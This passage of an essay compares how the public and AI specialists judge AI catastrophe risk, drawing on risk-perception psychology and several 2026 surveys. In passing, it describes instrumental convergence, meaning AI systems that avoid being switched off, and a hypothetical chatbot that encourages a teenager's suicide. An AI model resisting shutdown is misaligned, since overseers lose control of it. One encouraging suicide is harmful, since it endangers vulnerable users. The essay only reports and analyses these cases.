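That difference can reverse the overall judgment even when both groups agree on the size of the benefit and the risk. Suppose both give a development 2 points for benefit and 5 for risk. The public's overall score is 2 minus half of 5, or −0.5, and the experts' is 2 minus a third of 5, or about +0.3. Still, both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, which doesn't fit the idea that the public thinks only about danger.

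People who find a technology useful also tend to think it safe, a pattern that Brauner and colleagues note from earlier research. The more closely the two ratings move together, the harder it is to tell how much each one affects a person's overall judgment. The study's six-point scale also can't distinguish 50 deaths from a million, so the results can't show where either group thinks catastrophe begins.

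How heavily people weigh a harm also shouldn't affect how likely they think it is, so the weights can't explain the public's 35%. The experts' tendency to expect more effects of every kind from AI, good and bad, fits that result better. The weights don't explain why researchers put misuse and misinformation ahead of extinction either, since a person who discounts risk in general could discount all three equally.

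Experts also differ among themselves in their attitudes to AI. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts who work with it* reports that, in Pew Research Center's comparison of experts and the public, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Both groups are experts, so being an expert doesn't explain the gap between them.

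### Dread and the number of dead

Psychologists have studied an older version of this gap since the 1970s. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had four groups of Americans rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

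Only the professionals' answers closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The League's members and the students estimated that nuclear power killed the fewest people of all 30 hazards in an ordinary year, but they thought a disastrous year could be far worse.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, grouped the qualities that influence how people judge risks under two headings. A hazard arouses **dread** if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those who bear the risk aren't those who benefit. It is **unknown** if it is new, if people can't observe it, or if the harm comes late. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted it regulated.

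AI has most of these qualities. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of Pew about several large surveys, Americans are growing more worried about AI, partly because they feel that nobody can fundamentally control it. People can also dread a technology even when they forecast little harm from it, as they did with nuclear power. The public may therefore fear a 50-death event more than experts do, even though it gives one only a 35% chance. The parallel isn't exact, because the low nuclear forecasts were for years without a disaster, while the 2026 question was about the disaster itself.

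Dread is less able to explain what people say they fear. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for their thinking. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. If people feared most what was deadly and beyond control, that order should be reversed. Losing a job to a machine is also unfair and beyond the worker's control, so dread could account for that fear too, but a theory with this many factors can fit almost any ranking once the ranking is known.

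The theory is no better at explaining AI researchers' answers. If specialists judge by expected deaths, even a 1% chance of extinction should worry them enormously, since it equals 80 million expected deaths. Yet very few of those in the London survey put extinction first. Either they think the chance is far smaller than 1%, or they weren't multiplying probabilities by deaths when they answered.

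### Large numbers

People also respond weakly to the size of a death toll. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease put 15,000 people at risk, and 100,000 when it put 290,000 at risk. By these medians, an institute that saved 9,000 of the 15,000 would deserve the grant, but one that saved 90,000 of the 290,000 would not.

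In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let participants donate up to $5 of their pay. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened their sympathy for the girl.

This helps explain why the suicide of one named teenager can matter more in public debate than a forecast of millions of deaths. It may also partly explain why most people in the basic version of the extinction experiment didn't see extinction as uniquely bad.

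But a response that grows more slowly as the death toll rises doesn't by itself set the threshold for catastrophe at one death, or at any other number. Someone could give more to Rokia and still think the famine is worse. Specialists' scales also give less weight to each extra death as the toll rises. On the scale that Good Ancestors used in Australia, a disaster moves up one level at 41 deaths and another at 201, so the second step takes 160 more deaths. The scale's designers presumably chose this because equal steps would require hundreds of levels, not because they felt numb to large tolls. The experiments also asked about giving money, and people may consider the numbers more carefully when asked which of two disasters is worse.

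Insensitivity to numbers does not explain the difference between the forecasts of 35% and 62%. Both groups estimated the probability of the same event, so neither had to say how much worse one toll was than another.

### What each side knows

The public and specialists may have the same values but different information. Field tested a version of this idea by asking the 111 AI experts he surveyed how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

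Experts who knew AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence that knowing AI safety ideas shapes people's beliefs about AI risk is thin. The strongest correlation between knowing an idea and holding a belief was 0.30, so familiarity accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in answers. Knowing the safety ideas had almost no correlation (−0.06 to 0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who are already worried may also read more about safety. And the few safety researchers in the sample would know the terms and share the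 concern whether or not one had led to the other.

Field also gave each participant a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI misuse, and then asked for their views again. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. A short text may be too little to change people's minds, since the hour-long event at Harvard did raise most newcomers' estimates. However, the Harvard audience had chosen to attend.

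What people expect AI to become able to do seems to matter more than whether they know the terms. Experts who thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of 0.33), and the public's expectations differ from insiders' in the same way. In August 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic, and the company polled 1,334 of its own staff on mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report the results:

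| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The public's figure rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

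The two groups agree much more about the present. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each think today's AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. The article argues that if privileged access to AI models explained the gap, the groups should disagree about the present too. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who has watched several generations of unreleased models improve might learn little about what AI can do today but a lot about how fast it is changing.

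For some abilities, 19% to 40% of US adults say AI will never acquire them, compared with at most 2% of staff. The real figures for the public are probably a little lower. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the analysis left out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public on any question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

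Anthropic's staff also expect more harm. Most of them think US unemployment will be above 12% in 2030, whereas most US workers expect about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the findings. The rate is now 4.2%. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Insiders expect machines to be able to do people's jobs sooner, but Sacher and colleagues found no sign that they think differently about what happens then.

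The best available explanation of the public's lower forecast of a disaster is that the public expects AI to be less powerful. US workers think, on average, that AI will be able to do 28% of their work in 2030, while the average among Anthropic's staff is 75%. This explanation is incomplete, because superforecasters, few of whom build AI, gave the 50-death event a 70% chance, higher than the experts' figure. Practice at forecasting may matter as much as knowing about AI.

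Anthropic's staff also have a financial reason to believe in the company's product, as TecnoAndroid points out. Even a forecast of 12% unemployment promotes the product, because it implies that the product will be highly capable.

Different expectations don't explain why the public worries more. If they did, the experts who expect 12% unemployment would be the most worried about jobs, but experts in Pew's survey were less than half as likely as the public to be highly concerned about job losses. The comparison is loose because Pew surveyed different experts, two years earlier. In other research, too, knowing more about AI doesn't consistently raise or lower worry. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks from AI, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

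### A definition for each job

Some of the difference may come from what people need the line for, rather than from what they believe. If a teenager died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for months, the parents wouldn't need a threshold to object. A court would need evidence that ties the death to a defendant, such as a chat log in which the program encouraged the suicide. The company's engineers would need a test they could repeat on the next model, so they might simulate a thousand conversations with distressed teenagers and count the bad replies. A legislator writing a power to shut down AI models would need a line that an official couldn't stretch to cover any product the government dislikes.

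These people can draw the line in different places and still agree about how terrible the death was and how dangerous AI is. The clearest evidence is that the same people use different lines for different purposes. OpenAI does this in its two frameworks, and so did the two specialists who worked on both the Australian survey and the Delphi study.

Institutional needs explain more about laws and company policies than about surveys. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, experts and superforecasters the same question, no group was defending a product or drafting a statute, yet the answers still ranged from 35% to 70%. The AI researchers in the London survey were also free to name any worry. Institutional needs also can't explain why California's legislature halved its casualty threshold within a few months while the bill's main purpose stayed the same.

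### Disagreement about causes

People who agree on what would be terrible may disagree about whether it could happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points at which arguments about AI part ways. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Their material was 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many prominent AI scientists and executives. The method has four steps:

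1. Language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and break it into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated.
2. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and check whether one person could consistently hold both.
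4. Where nobody could, they find the premises that clash, and separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two guests settled another one.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, so that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

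Over the whole collection, Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements divided like this:

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and similar risks | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. More than a third of the premises in the extinction debate were factual, but only 19% of the disagreements were about facts, so the two sides mostly accept the same facts and disagree about what will follow from them.

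In the debate about relationships, such as whether a chatbot can be a real companion, values and definitions by contrast came up more than their share of the premises would predict. This debate includes only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, though, so the excess could be chance. On the podcast, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest the reductions she had measured, but he prefers human contact and doesn't think comfort from a machine is the same kind of good, so a better measurement of loneliness wouldn't settle their disagreement.

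The study compares optimists with pessimists, nearly all of them specialists or close to it, so it can't show directly why the public differs from either group. It also depends on language models to sort the disagreements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but checking an extracted argument is easier than deciding whether a disagreement is about causes or values. People also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 43% of the value premises and may have missed others.

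Still, the findings may help explain why so few AI researchers name extinction. Ten of the podcast's optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and a researcher who believes that has good reason to worry about something else first. Different beliefs about causes could also lead to different forecasts of a 50-death event, though nobody has broken down the public's reasoning in the same way. But such beliefs can't explain a disagreement between people whose forecasts match. For example, two people might both expect chatbots to contribute to 100 suicides a year but disagree about whether that is a catastrophe.

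### Misjudgement or omission?

Specialists sometimes conclude that the public misjudges risk, and the experiments on large numbers give them some support. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent one death a year that would make national news, and the second would prevent ten that nobody would trace to AI. If the regulator chooses the first out of sympathy for the known victim, nine more people die each year, and the sincerity of the public's feelings doesn't justify that.

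Slovic made the opposite complaint in 1987, that specialists leave out what matters to the people exposed. He thought that lay people sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts did, one that included legitimate concerns omitted from formal assessments, such as whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily and whether those who bore it also gained from it.

That complaint has some merit in the case of AI. Most of Anthropic's staff expect national unemployment to reach levels seen in few modern recessions, but 95% expect their own company to employ more people within a year, according to NDTV. In Pew's survey, more than three-quarters of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them, WSOC-TV reports. The experts in Aachen gave risk less weight than the public did, perhaps because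 they judged it more calmly or perhaps because they had more to gain. Total deaths or dollars don't show whether the exchange is fair or whether some people bear the risk while others profit.

Specialists are also worse at judging risk than their confidence suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts were more accurate. Brauner and colleagues note that the two groups often agree about hurricanes and cyclones, especially in high-risk places, where people have seen the damage themselves. Neither group has experienced an AI catastrophe.

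Both complaints can be right, because they concern different questions. The first is how many people a model is likely to kill. It has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and someone who ignores the difference between 9,000 and 90,000 deaths will get it wrong. The second is whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it, which training in machine learning doesn't help anyone answer.

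One way to tell misjudgement from a difference in values is to give people the numbers and see whether they change their minds. The University of Queensland's survey came close to this by asking about a 1% risk of catastrophe. The half who refused the risk may have had trouble imagining what 1% means, but they can't have refused because they thought the risk was higher, since the question stated it.
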